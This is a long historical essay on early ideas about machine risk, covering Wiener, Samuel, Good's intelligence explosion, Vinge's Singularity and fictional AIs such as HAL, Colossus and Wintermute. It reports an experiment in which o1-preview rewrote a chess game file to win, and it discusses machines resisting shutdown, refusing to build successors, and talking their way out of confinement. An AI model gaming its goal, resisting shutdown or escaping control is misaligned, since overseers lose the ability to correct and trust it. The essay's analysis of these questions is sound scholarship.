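Ascher went further than the stories. She thought a wrong analysis of the problem, in which the people who set the task overlook or misinterpret part of it, was more dangerous than a wrong instruction. A second programmer can find a missing line of code by checking the program against the plan, but if the plan itself leaves something out, the program will pass the check. She considered wrong analyses most likely when a problem involves human feelings and social life, and she asked analysts to admit the limits of their competence in such cases.

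### A goal that nobody could measure

The most technical story in her survey is "The Maker of Computing Machines" by George R. Price, published in Computers and Automation in 1957. It retells the Bible with God as an inventor. An old man with a white beard builds computers, keeps the best two in a garden, drives them out when they break into his laboratory, and later destroys all but eight of their kind in a flood.

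Price explains that each computer learns through a part called the Evaluator, which receives signals of success or failure. It strengthens the connections in use after a success and weakens them after a failure, so a machine that has fallen down a rocky slope avoids the slope afterwards. One of the built-in goals is for a machine to keep its form. When somebody bolts a machine to the ground and rearranges its insides, its wheels spin frantically and hoarse sounds come from its loudspeaker. The best models also have a Super-Evaluator, which plans ahead and develops new goals from experience. The old man lets these new goals grow stronger than the original ones, hoping they will turn into benevolence. Instead, the machines destroy one another, sometimes by slowly taking one another apart.

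The old man explains the problem to his son. To make a machine that seeks light, he only has to connect a light sensor to the Evaluator. To make a benevolent machine, he would need a sensor that measures benevolence, and he can't think how to build one. He tries giving the machines a detailed list of rules, but they follow some, ignore others, and on the whole behave slightly worse. In Ascher's account of the ending, the old man realises that the next series must have benevolence as a goal. When his son urges him to destroy the present machines before they escape, he says there is no need, because "They will do it for us."

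Ascher calls the story an allegory, which limits what it can show about computers. The vicious machines represent people, and Price gave them human history because that was his subject. But the old man's explanation holds without the allegory. Training by reward requires measuring what is wanted, and no instrument measures some of the things people want most. Price described this difficulty in a computing magazine in 1957, more than forty years before the Singularity Institute was founded.

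### Wiener and the tales about wishes

Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science*, begins by arguing against the belief, held by many people, that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it and that Butler's fears were therefore groundless.

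His counterexample was a program for playing checkers (draughts), developed at IBM. The simplest kind of game-playing program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, with a fixed weight for each. A learning program also reviews its past games, works out which weights would have best fitted the games that were won, and uses those weights in later play. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of play, such a program could clearly beat its programmer at checkers, although the machines were still only fair amateurs at chess.

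Wiener then considered why people might fail to stop a machine in time. Even if they can switch it off, they have to know when to do so, and a fast machine may finish before anyone understands what it is doing. He compared this with locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles work but the patient falls over because they send him no information about the position of his body. Wiener made this argument a year before a 1961 editorial in a local newspaper, quoted by Ascher, reassured nervous readers that "one can always pull out the plug".

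Wiener was also concerned about the purpose given to the machine. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may make so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier. A learning machine for nuclear war would have to practise on war games, since real wars would probably leave nobody alive. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. Wiener concluded that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt should be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

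The same article contains all three of his tales of magic:

- In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" the enchanted broom nearly drowns the boy. Wiener added that if the boy had needed to look up the spell for stopping it in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.
- In the *Arabian Nights* a fisherman frees a genie from a bottle and learns that it has sworn to kill him.
- In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" a man wishes for £200. An official arrives from the factory where his son works, to tell him that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation.

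Wiener said that tales such as "The Sorcerer's Apprentice," "The Fisherman and the Genie" and "The Monkey's Paw" assume that magic is literal-minded. This is true of the broom and the paw, but the genie understands the fisherman and wants to kill him out of malice. "The Monkey's Paw" fits Wiener's argument best, because the man gets exactly the £200 he wishes for and could not have guessed that it would be compensation for his son's death.

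The tales illustrate Wiener's argument, but it does not depend on them. He argues that when two very different agencies work together and one has told the other only part of the purpose, the result will be unsatisfactory. He makes the same point without magic in his example of the bottle factory. The tales may have given him a sense of how complete the failure could be, since the man in Jacobs's story loses his son, while a factory owner with too many bottles loses his money. Butler is the only writer about machines whom Wiener credits with a forecast. Wiener does not mention Asimov, whose laws had been in print for eighteen years, and nothing in the article suggests that he owed anything to robot stories.

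Wiener was still using the comparison in 1964. The Marginalian (2019) quotes a passage from his book of that year, *God & Golem, Inc.*, about leaving decisions to "an inexorable magic or an inexorable machine", which people must ask the right questions in advance without fully understanding how it will answer them. The tales also appeared in journalism. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in the October issue of *Fortune*, began with the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of the science fiction magazines.

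### Samuel's reply

The photograph accompanying Burck's article shows Arthur Samuel of IBM at the controls, playing the checkers program he had written. Samuel therefore knew Wiener's main example better than Wiener did, and he published a refutation in *Science* in September 1960. In its central passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that any intentions it appears to have belong to the programmer, who specified either the intentions in advance or the rules for deriving them. Anyone who disagrees, he argued, must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes a version in which Samuel says "Wiener, to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in."

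Samuel was right that the machine has no will of its own, but Wiener's examples do not depend on its having one. The bottle factory ruins its owner because it carries out exactly the intention its programmer specified. Samuel even allows for "subsidiary" intentions that the machine derives from the programmer's, and this is where Wiener expected surprises. The two men also meant different things when they discussed what comes out of a machine. As Samuel said, everything the checkers program did followed from its instructions and the games it had studied. But it also played better checkers than Samuel, who wrote it, so it produced something he could not have put in on purpose, and Wiener's argument required only this.

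Samuel offered a choice between believing in magic and believing that people are mechanical. The Erewhonian writer in Butler's "Book of the Machines" had cheerfully accepted the second.

Samuel had not changed his mind twenty years later. Samuel (1981), in draft comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, accused him of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and called his fears largely unjustified. This was a fair judgement of the previous two decades. The automatic factory had arrived more slowly than Wiener predicted, partly because few people in the 1950s realised how hard it would be to give machines sight. But it is weaker evidence against Wiener's 1960 warning, because he was worried about machines that were too fast to interrupt and trusted with important decisions, and few such machines existed in 1981.

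In the same comments, Samuel endorsed a remark from Wiener's calmer period, that machines are dangerous because they embody "our own stupidities and shortcomings". A badly chosen purpose is one of those shortcomings. In the *U.S. News & World Report* interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener also blamed people, saying that the danger was essentially "intellectual laziness". Their real disagreement was about how likely people were to make a disastrous mistake and how much time they would have to correct it.

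### Obedient machines outside fiction

Asimov's laws have attracted engineers as well as critics. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small robot with a rule modelled on the First Law. Before acting, the robot simulated how each possible move would affect itself and a second robot that stood in for a human. If the "human" was heading for a hole, the robot moved to intercept it, and this worked. When two "humans" headed for the hole at once, the robot spent so long switching between them in 14 of 33 trials that both fell in.

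The robot behaved much like Speedy, although it faced two equal claims under one law rather than two conflicting laws. A programmer could cure the hesitation by making the robot stick to its first choice. Getting a robot to recognise harm is harder. The researchers had told this one in advance where the hole was and that falling into it was bad, so it did not have to recognise harm itself. A household robot would need to recognise scalds, debts and humiliation, which is the same problem as the old man's missing sensor. Vernor Vinge had raised a separate objection in 1993, that rules strict enough to work would leave a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and in 2004 the Singularity Institute had attacked the laws in a campaign called "3 Laws Unsafe".

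An experiment by Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) is closer to the wish tales. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, they told several language models to win against a powerful chess program and gave them access to the computer running the game. Without any suggestion that it do so, OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes rewrote the file that recorded the positions of the pieces so that its opponent was hopelessly lost and resigned. Some of the other models tried this only after the researchers had told them that ordinary play would fail.

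As with the monkey's paw, the result matched the wording of the request but defeated its purpose, though here the researchers had deliberately left the file within reach to see what would happen. Wiener attributed such accidents to incomplete communication, which does not explain this failure very well, because o1-preview wrote in its reasoning that the task was to win and not necessarily to win fairly. The model described the distinction that mattered and then acted on the more convenient interpretation. A more careful instruction would have ruled out this particular trick, but the experimenters would still have had to anticipate others.

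## Computers that outthink their makers, 1959 to 1984

Wiener and Samuel had argued about whether a computer could produce anything its programmer had not put in. By 1962 computers were proving simple theorems, sometimes more neatly than their programmers would have. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, thought the old saying that a computer does only what it is told had "begun to wear thin". He asked what would happen once a machine could take over the design of machines. He published his answer three times between 1959 and 1965, and each version contains steps that the others leave out.

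### The intelligence explosion, step by step

*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture given at an IBM laboratory in December 1958, contains the earliest version. Good imagined a machine that could design a better one, and guessed that it might cost $100 million. He thought an "explosion" would clearly occur at that point. Machines would take over every problem of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. Good thought this could lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. The important thing, he wrote, would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings". Williamson had given his humanoids that aim in 1947, and they pursued it by forbidding people nearly everything.

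Good also expected little warning, because he suspected that an artificial brain would be of no real use until it was near a "critical size". The world would then pass quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He valued work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because he thought it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

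In his 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good described how builders would begin with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense they could probably match a human baby, and spending a small percentage more would get them to the baby Newton. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. This assumes that the step from an ordinary mind to a great one is small. Good made the same assumption in 1965 when he answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that building a machine with a man's intelligence was pointless because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be a poor bargain, but thought that doubling the cost would probably buy one far cleverer than any person.

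The version that people quote is shorter. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put the argument into a few lines. Written out in full, it runs:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities in which it would surpass them.
3. The machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
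4. The same is true of each new machine in turn, and the improvements do not run out early.
5. Machines will therefore leave human intelligence far behind, and the first of them is the last invention that people need to make.

Good left the fourth line out in 1965, and the conclusion needs it. Some invented figures show why. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, its successor scores 120, and each later gain is r times the one before. If r is less than 1, the scores never pass

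100 + 20/(1 − r).

The machines level off at 140 with r at 0.5 and at 300 with r at 0.9. With r at 1.1, the score after fifty rounds of design is above 23,000 and still rising. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they are all finished within two years, whatever r is, so the machines could improve extremely fast and still stop at 140. In 1962 Good had defined "explosive" in terms of speed, as far faster than anything that had ever occurred in any science, but his 1965 conclusion that machines would leave us far behind is about the level they would reach.

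In a note to the 1962 essay, he wondered whether brains above a certain size, natural or artificial, might become impossible to organise, just as companies and countries can be too large. He preferred other explanations of why people are not cleverer, for instance that a bigger head would make us top-heavy. If machines did have a size limit, he wrote, the main hope of explosive progress would lie in specially bred men and women. He considered it "odds on" that there was no such limit, but offered no calculation. In a note printed after the essay, an editor objected that some problems might hold up even a very good machine for a long time, and gave psychical research as an example.

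Good's forecasts were too early. In the lecture he estimated that the work would take twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5, if it succeeded within a century at all. In 1962 he guessed 1978. By 1965 he thought somebody would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. Nobody did. Because the five steps contain no dates, this counts against them less than against his estimates of cost and difficulty.

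The 1965 paper opens by claiming that "the survival of man" depends on building such a machine early. Good proposed to value it at a "megakeynes", a million times what one economist reckoned John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world. He added that "the sign is uncertain", so its value could be negative, and he allowed that the human race might become redundant. The machine would be the last necessary invention only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The quotation in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* stops just before this proviso. The proviso is the weakest part of the argument, because people can trust a machine's advice about controlling it only if it is already acting in their interest. Somebody therefore has to solve at least part of the control problem before asking the machine for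 help.

### Good's remark about science fiction

Immediately after the proviso, Good wrote that it was curious how seldom anyone made "this point" outside science fiction, and that it was "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". A page later he said that his remarks might seem fanciful but were "very real and urgent" to him, and deserved emphasis outside science fiction. When Vernor Vinge quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity*, he replaced the sentences about fiction with an ellipsis.

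The remark is solid evidence that Good had read stories which made the point, whether he meant the last invention or the need for control. There is no such evidence for Turing or Wiener, who drew on no fiction about machines except Butler's. But Good did not say that he got the idea from a story. His word "curious" suggests that he reached the conclusion himself and was surprised to find it in fiction, though he could also have met the idea in a magazine and been surprised that his colleagues ignored it.

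His references do not settle the matter. For the explosion Good cited three works, numbered 22, 34 and 44 in his list, and all three are his own:

- a 1951 review of a book by D. R. Hartree, in the journal of the Royal Statistical Society;
- the IBM lecture, printed in 1959;
- the essay of 1962.

Good had already cited the 1951 review for the same idea in the essay, so he evidently dated his own version to that year, when Turing was giving his radio talk about machines that would outstrip us. Campbell had written about machines that designed their own successors in 1932. Good did not cite Campbell or any other fiction writer for the intelligence explosion, possibly because he wanted his argument to be taken seriously as science.

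### The machine that would not design its replacement

Good described one story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He gave no title or author, and the story remains unidentified. Campbell's two stories about self-improving machines do not match this description, because his machines build their successors willingly.

It is unclear whether Good took the difficulty from the story. In 1962, without mentioning any fiction, he had written that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself, and had given much the same answer as he did three years later. He may have read the story before writing the 1962 essay and seen no need to mention it, or he may have thought of the selfish machine himself and come across the story afterwards.

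The objection points to a real gap in the argument. An ultraintelligent machine is by definition able to design a better one, but the explosion happens only if it does so, and the ability doesn't give it a motive. Good replied that a machine unwilling to replace itself could still improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. The explosion would then continue, because a machine that fears being replaced has no reason to refuse a better memory.

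Good's reply has two weaknesses. First, if the machine wants to go on pursuing its present aims, it has to know that the improved version will share them, and a change that leaves it unrecognisable gives it the same worry that people have about building it. Second, the machine in the story has refused an order. Good treated the refusal as a delay to progress and found a way round it, but a machine that refuses to make itself obsolete is not docile, and the benefit he promised depended on its being docile. In 1962 he had spoken of "permitting" the machine to grow, but by 1965 he described it as simply acquiring the equipment.

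### American and Russian machines

Good's 1962 essay also contains a political forecast. He argued that it would be economical for machines to communicate directly and act as one, whereas human committees rely on speech, which is slow. He wanted there eventually to be a single machine, controlled by the United Nations, to prevent conflict between machines. If the first two were built in America and Russia, they might meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and would "presumably decide to connect themselves together into a single machine". He wrote "Oracles of the world unite!" and called this a possible route to world government.

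Four years later the British novelist D. F. Jones based a thriller on the same event. In *Colossus* (1966), the United States gives a sealed computer control of its nuclear weapons so that no human mistake can start a war. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart called Guardian and asks for a connection. The two computers begin with mathematics, soon exchange material that no human can follow, and effectively become one machine. When the governments cut the link, the machines fire missiles until it is restored.

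Good's version came first, so he can't have taken it from Jones. The likeness is fairly specific, since both versions have the same two countries, a communications link, machines that decide for themselves to merge, and world government at the end. Even so, anyone in the early 1960s would have expected the first two giant computers to be in America and Russia, and a writer who started there had only two obvious choices, to have them fight or join. Nothing besides the resemblance indicates that Jones had read the essay.

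Good and Jones disagreed about how the merger would affect everybody else. Good's joined machine gives sensible advice, which people are presumably free to ignore. Jones worked out why they might not be. If a deterrent's owners can switch it off, a traitor or a frightened president can too, so the builders of Colossus deliberately make it impossible to interfere with. They reason correctly about the Soviet Union but don't consider that they might need protection from the computer itself. Williamson's inventor had made the same mistake out of distrust of other people.

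In the 1970 film of the novel, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the machine announces that its makers built it to prevent war and that it has done so. It offers to end famine, overpopulation and disease if people obey, and predicts that they will come to love it. Colossus has fulfilled its instructions literally, because its makers wanted both peace and independence but specified only peace. But Jones's plot doesn't show that the bargain is bad, and the scientist who says "Never" to the computer at the end of the film gives no reason. Someone who believed nuclear war was otherwise likely could prefer Colossus, as Asimov's Susan Calvin preferred the Machines.

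### Whether people can still switch it off

History of Information records that Stanley Kubrick consulted Good while making *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Here a researcher directly advised the maker of a film about a thinking computer, but it is less clear how Kubrick used the advice. HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter, designs no better computer and shows no sign of improving itself, so the film lacks the idea for which Good is remembered.

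HAL wrongly reports a fault in the ship's antenna. The two astronauts who are awake go where it cannot hear them and discuss disconnecting it, but it reads their lips. It kills one of them and their three hibernating colleagues. The survivor, Bowman, gets back inside the ship and removes HAL's memory piece by piece while it pleads with him to stop. He then learns from a recording the real purpose of the voyage, which HAL had known all along.

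Kubrick and his co-writer Arthur C. Clarke gave two explanations of the killing. In the film, HAL tells Bowman that the mission is too important to let him endanger it. In Clarke's novel, published the same year, HAL, who has never slept, thinks of disconnection as a kind of death. An engineer could build a machine without the fear of death, but the mission alone would still give it the reason to avoid shutdown that Omohundro described in 2008. The film gives that reason in only one line of dialogue.

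Clarke's novel also explains the false alarm. HAL is supposed to give the crew accurate information but has orders to hide the purpose of the voyage from them, and it cannot do both. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, used HAL as an example of a computer that calculates consequences, and suggested that people might prefer machines that follow clear ethical rules. A rule against killing would have saved the crew, but in Clarke's account rules also cause the trouble, because nobody had checked HAL's two instructions against each other. Asimov's Speedy ends up circling a pool on Mercury for the same reason. Wilks, a computer scientist, also remembered HAL as concluding that it must destroy itself, whereas in the film it begs to stay on.

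James P. Hogan, a British novelist who had worked in the computer industry, made the off switch the subject of an experiment in *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979). The novel begins on the Moon, where people ask a computer network to clear a ridge quickly. They expect it to send earth-moving machines. Instead, it bombards the ridge using the launcher that normally hurls material off the Moon, and nearly kills a party working nearby. The network had no instruction against doing this because nobody had thought of it.

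Hogan's characters need a cleverer successor to the network on Earth, partly because a system with more common sense would not have bombarded the ridge. But a cleverer system might also find ways to keep itself running, and they have to learn whether it would before the world depends on it. Testing a small version would prove little about a large one, so they build a full-scale system, Spartacus, on a space station with no connection to Earth. They give it an instinct to survive, send soldiers along and try to switch it off.

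This is the most fully reasoned of these plots, and the design of the test can be judged apart from the story. If the people on the station fail to shut Spartacus down, they learn something important, with losses that the people on Earth can bear. If they succeed, they learn much less, because they expect trouble and have prepared for it. The operators of a network on Earth would be busy with other things, and people who relied on it for food and power might suffer badly if it were turned off, like the inhabitants of Forster's Machine. Giving Spartacus a survival instinct makes the test harsher than it needs to be if a normal system has none. But if a system can acquire a reason to resist shutdown from its goals, as HAL does in the film, the instinct represents a motive that could arise anyway.

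The ending doesn't meet the same standard. Spartacus is beating the soldiers when it works out that the moving shapes it has been fighting are intelligent, and it stops. The ending depends on that recognition leading to restraint, but Hogan gives no argument that it would, and many people have kept fighting enemies they knew were intelligent.

### A computer that loses interest

The Polish writer Stanislaw Lem doubted that a machine far more intelligent than us would care enough about its job to fight over it. His *Golem XIV*, which he published in part in 1973 and completed in 1981, is presented as a set of lectures by a computer, with a foreword by one of the people who worked with it. In the story, the American military spends a fortune building ever more capable computers to plan strategy. One of these, Golem XIV, declares that it has no interest in American military supremacy, and it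 doesn't change its mind when threatened with dismantling. It considers questions about the nature of being more important, and remarks that the best guarantee of peace is universal disarmament. The army gives up on it, and it lectures to scholars at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Lem also gives Golem reasons for its attitude. In the first lecture, it describes humans as carriers that evolution produced to pass on a genetic code. Reason helped the carriers survive, but they then used it for other things, including philosophy, that do nothing for the code. A computer built for strategy might outgrow strategy in the same way. If so, alignment is harder than wording an instruction well. Over millions of years of trial and error, evolution rewarded almost nothing except reproduction, yet it still produced people who choose to have no children.

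The comparison shows that a mind can end up with aims other than those that shaped it, but not that a mind drops its aims as it becomes more intelligent. Golem still has aims, because a machine that wanted nothing would have no reason to lecture or to prefer philosophy to military strategy. Lem appears to assume that any sufficiently intelligent mind would share that preference. The assumption fits a philosophical novelist's own interests, but it might be quite wrong about a machine whose training had rewarded it for thinking about strategy.

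Golem also differs from Good on how intelligence grows. It describes intelligence as rising through levels separated by barriers, with no mind below a barrier able to tell what lies above. A machine that tried to climb would risk itself, so the one in Good's anonymous story may have had a better reason for refusing than fear of losing its job. Golem finally falls silent, and its listeners do not know whether it has climbed further or broken down. It has neither harmed people nor replaced them, and they are obsolete only as company for it.

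### Bans and police

Frank Herbert's *Dune* appeared in the same year as Good's claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In the novel, a crusade called the Butlerian Jihad leads to a religious commandment never to build a machine "in the likeness of a human mind". A character explains that people once handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but this only let other people with machines enslave them. The motive she gives for the ban, fear of the machines' owners, is closer to Butler's article about the Rothschilds than to his call for war against the machines, even though the crusade's name suggests the latter.

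Herbert thought through the consequences of banning computers. His society still needs computation, so it trains people called Mentats to do the calculating, and its starship pilots rely on a drug that lets them see safe courses ahead. The empire has come to depend on the one desert planet that produces the drug, and most of the plot is a struggle to control it.

Herbert had much less to say about how to enforce a ban. It is hard to believe that nobody would cheat for ten thousand years, especially since a ruler who secretly built a thinking machine would gain a great advantage over rivals who obeyed the ban. His main answer is religious horror, which might deter believers. But the novel's glossary mentions two planets, Ix and Richese, that escaped the worst of the crusade and still lead in machinery, and it leaves the details to an imaginary work of history.

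William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) deals with enforcing limits on artificial intelligence. In its future, AIs are legal property, and one even has limited Swiss citizenship, but an international police force named after Turing watches them. The force exists to prevent the loop of self-improvement that Good described. One hacker tells another that the Turing police will wipe out any AI that starts looking for ways to make itself smarter, and that its builders have wired in the means to do so. The name shows that Gibson knew who Turing was. He may not have read Good, since by 1984 an author could have found self-improving machines in fifty years of magazines.

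Wintermute, the artificial intelligence at the centre of the plot, wants to join with another, but physical restraints prevent it. It cannot remove them itself, and its builders have made it unable to learn the password it needs, so it hires people. One of them, a burnt-out hacker called Case, works for it because it has arranged a cure for his damaged nerves and put sacs of poison in his blood that only his employer can neutralise. When three Turing agents arrest Case, Wintermute kills them with machines it controls nearby.

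Gibson reasons convincingly about why such a regime fails. The restraints on the machine itself work well, but it gets round them through people, who can be paid, cured or blackmailed. The police have to watch everyone with something to gain, as well as the computers. That includes the owners, because a member of the family that owns Wintermute had the wish to merge built into it. One of the agents asks Case whether he understands what he is doing, and compares his arrangement to the pacts with demons that people had dreamed of for thousands of years.

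Gibson says almost nothing about what the merged intelligence would do with its freedom. It speaks to Case once more, and he asks how things are different now. It replies that they aren't, and tells him that it has found another of its kind among signals from a distant star.

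## Vernor Vinge and the Singularity, 1966 to 1993

Gibson never had to show how his merged intelligence thought. Vernor Vinge, a novelist who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, came to believe that no writer could. Authors cannot work out the thoughts of a character much more intelligent than they are, because doing so would require the character's intelligence. By 1993 Vinge had extended this argument into a forecast about the future of the human race.

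### A difficulty for novelists

In 2003 Vinge told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that he liked both hard science fiction, in which writers extrapolate as carefully as they can from real science, and history on the scale of Olaf Stapledon, the British novelist who wrote *Star Maker*, which could include interstellar empires. He found that the two conflicted. Careful extrapolation suggested that people would create something more intelligent than themselves long before they ruled other planets. The empires would then belong to posthumans, whom neither he nor his readers could understand.

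Vinge had come near the problem in "Bookworm, Run!", the first story he sold in the United States, which *Analog* printed in 1966. According to Wikipedia's article on the story, its hero is a surgically altered chimpanzee with human-level intelligence and a wireless link to his brain. Vinge could draw on his own mind to imagine how such an ape thinks, but he could not have written a person given the same improvement. The story appeared a year after Good's paper on the intelligence explosion, but Vinge told Blaschke that he had "discovered" the paper, which suggests that he did not start from it.

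*True Names* (1981) grew out of an experience that Vinge described to Kevin Kelly in *Singular Visionary*. In the late 1970s, he was using his university's computer from home when a stranger began typing messages to him, and each tried to find out who the other was. Vinge finally typed that he had to go because he was really a personality simulator, then realised that he had just lived a science fiction story. In the novella, people meet on a computer network behind invented identities. Vinge later cited it for the idea of an artificial mind that is very slow because it runs on weak hardware, another kind of character that a human author can write.

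In his later novels Vinge looked for ways to avoid describing greater minds. *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) takes place millions of years after the book it follows. Its characters have skipped the intervening time in stasis and return to an Earth from which everyone else has vanished. They can argue about whether the others became something greater or died, and Vinge does not have to describe either. The book also led to one printing of his famous essay, as *Technological Singularity* in *Whole Earth Review*. The guest editor wrote in his introduction that the idea had haunted him since he read the novel.

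In Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), an invented law of nature limits how intelligent a mind can be in each part of the galaxy. Vinge later explained that technology in one region, the Slow Zone, stops improving after a few hundred years. Superintelligences live in another region, the Transcend. In Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens, it will be “very obvious”*, he said that the Zones made the Singularity a matter of space instead of time and admitted that they rested on a magical assumption.

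One superintelligence in the book does talk to the humans, who want its help against a destructive power called the Blight. In Vinge's summary, it answers like a homeowner who does not want a shooting match with the neighbour who is poisoning the plants. Readers can understand that motive, so either Vinge simplified a mind he could not portray, or at least some motives of greater minds would make sense to us.

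### The word "Singularity"

Vinge first used the term "singularity" in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In January 1983 he published a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*. He calls it his first "fling at the Singularity" in print in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction has no earlier example of the word in this sense. In *Omni* he compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole. He said it already haunted some science fiction writers, because anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

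The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word before Vinge. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation between them about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge apparently found the passage when he looked for precursors in the early 1990s, about ten years after he had adopted the word. He thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence essential to the idea. Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero, so two of them could easily have chosen it independently. Vinge later had to explain that he meant a place where a simple model fails, and did not expect anything to become infinite.

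In the *Omni* piece, Vinge already moves from a difficulty in writing fiction to a claim about history. In 1993 he wrote that science fiction writers had perhaps been the first to feel the Singularity's effect, as "an opaque wall across the future". Their difficulty is weak evidence that the Singularity is coming. It arose because they assumed that greater minds would arrive soon, so it cannot also support that assumption. Vinge needed another reason to expect such minds, and he found it in computer hardware.

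### Four routes and a date

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored, lists four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network wakes up, together with its users.
- People become so closely connected to computers that they count as superhuman.
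- Biologists improve the human intellect.

The first three depend largely on hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Vinge expected this trend to lead to superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising this for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

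The date depends heavily on how much computing a brain does. At a workshop in 1992, some participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while others thought the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles about every two years, the smaller gap closes in about 20 years, around 2012, and the larger in about 66, around 2058. Most participants accepted Hans Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years.

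In notes he added to *Technological Singularity* in 2003, Vinge said the best argument against his forecast was that hardware as powerful as a brain would still need the right software. He suggested, half joking, that software's effectiveness might grow only with the logarithm of hardware power. Going from a million units of hardware to a billion would then improve the software only as much as going from a thousand to a million. No runaway would occur in such a world, but Vinge kept the dates he had forecast.

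By October 2026, nobody had shown a machine that surpasses people in every kind of thinking. But AI systems were doing part of the research that goes into their successors, the step Vinge expected to start runaway improvement. The period he predicted has a little over four years left, so his forecast could still come true.

### Bans, locks and rules

Vinge thought that governments could not prevent the Singularity even if all of them were terrified of it. He argued that every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or artistic advantage, so a country that bans one only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

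This argument is hard to reconcile with his claim that a superhuman machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. If so, a country gains nothing by building the first one, and a government that believed Vinge would have no reason to race. His argument works better for earlier machines, which are still tools and benefit their owners. A government would have to stop at the last safe machine without knowing which one that was. In 2003 he described the outcome he feared most, in which two states race to superhuman power and surrender all human judgement in the last few hours.

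K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote about nanotechnology, had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could safely examine and use their results. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. While a master spends five minutes making coffee, the prisoner has about nine and a half years to plan. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually think of "helpful advice" that would also set him free.

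The prisoner has plenty of time to think, but he does not learn about the outside world any faster. If a master takes a minute to type a reply, the prisoner waits almost two years for it. A strict master could also keep him confined by ignoring all his advice, however well he had thought it out, but nobody would build such a machine in order to ignore it. Confinement is hard mainly because people want to act on what the machine tells them, and each time they do, they weaken the confinement a little.

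Drexler's approach could also take the form of built-in rules like Asimov's. Vinge rejected these because he thought unrestricted machines would outcompete any that obeyed them. He still found the idea of an obedient superhuman slave wonderful. With a thousand times its owner's abilities, it could grant every safe wish and have 99.9 per cent of its time left over. His objection assumes that safety rules put a machine at a competitive disadvantage and that nobody enforces them. Building codes make bridges more expensive, but inspectors keep firms that ignore the codes from driving the others out of business.

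### Animals and amplified people

Vinge thought extinction was one possible result of the Singularity, but perhaps not the most frightening. He pointed to the many ways people treat animals. Posthumans might still use minds of roughly human ability, for example inside machines or as lower parts of a larger mind. Some of these minds might be so single-minded that they would be put in a mental hospital today, and they might be the nearest thing to humans left.

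Vinge countered this with a rule that he remembered hearing from Good in the 1960s but could not find a source for, that people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. Most of his friends did not believe in it, because it is hard to say what anyone gains by following it. Vinge also recognised that the comparison with animals is incomplete, because people will set the starting conditions for their successors, while rabbits had no part in designing us. He likened this to starting an avalanche, where a small push can matter a great deal but nobody may know which push is right.

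He then argued for intelligence amplification, which means improving people with computers instead of building a separate mind. He thought this would be much easier, because the human brain already contains solutions to the hardest problems. A person with a doctorate and a good workstation, he wrote, could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, designing decision programs that take guidance from the user as well as give answers, and treating the internet as a combined human and machine tool.

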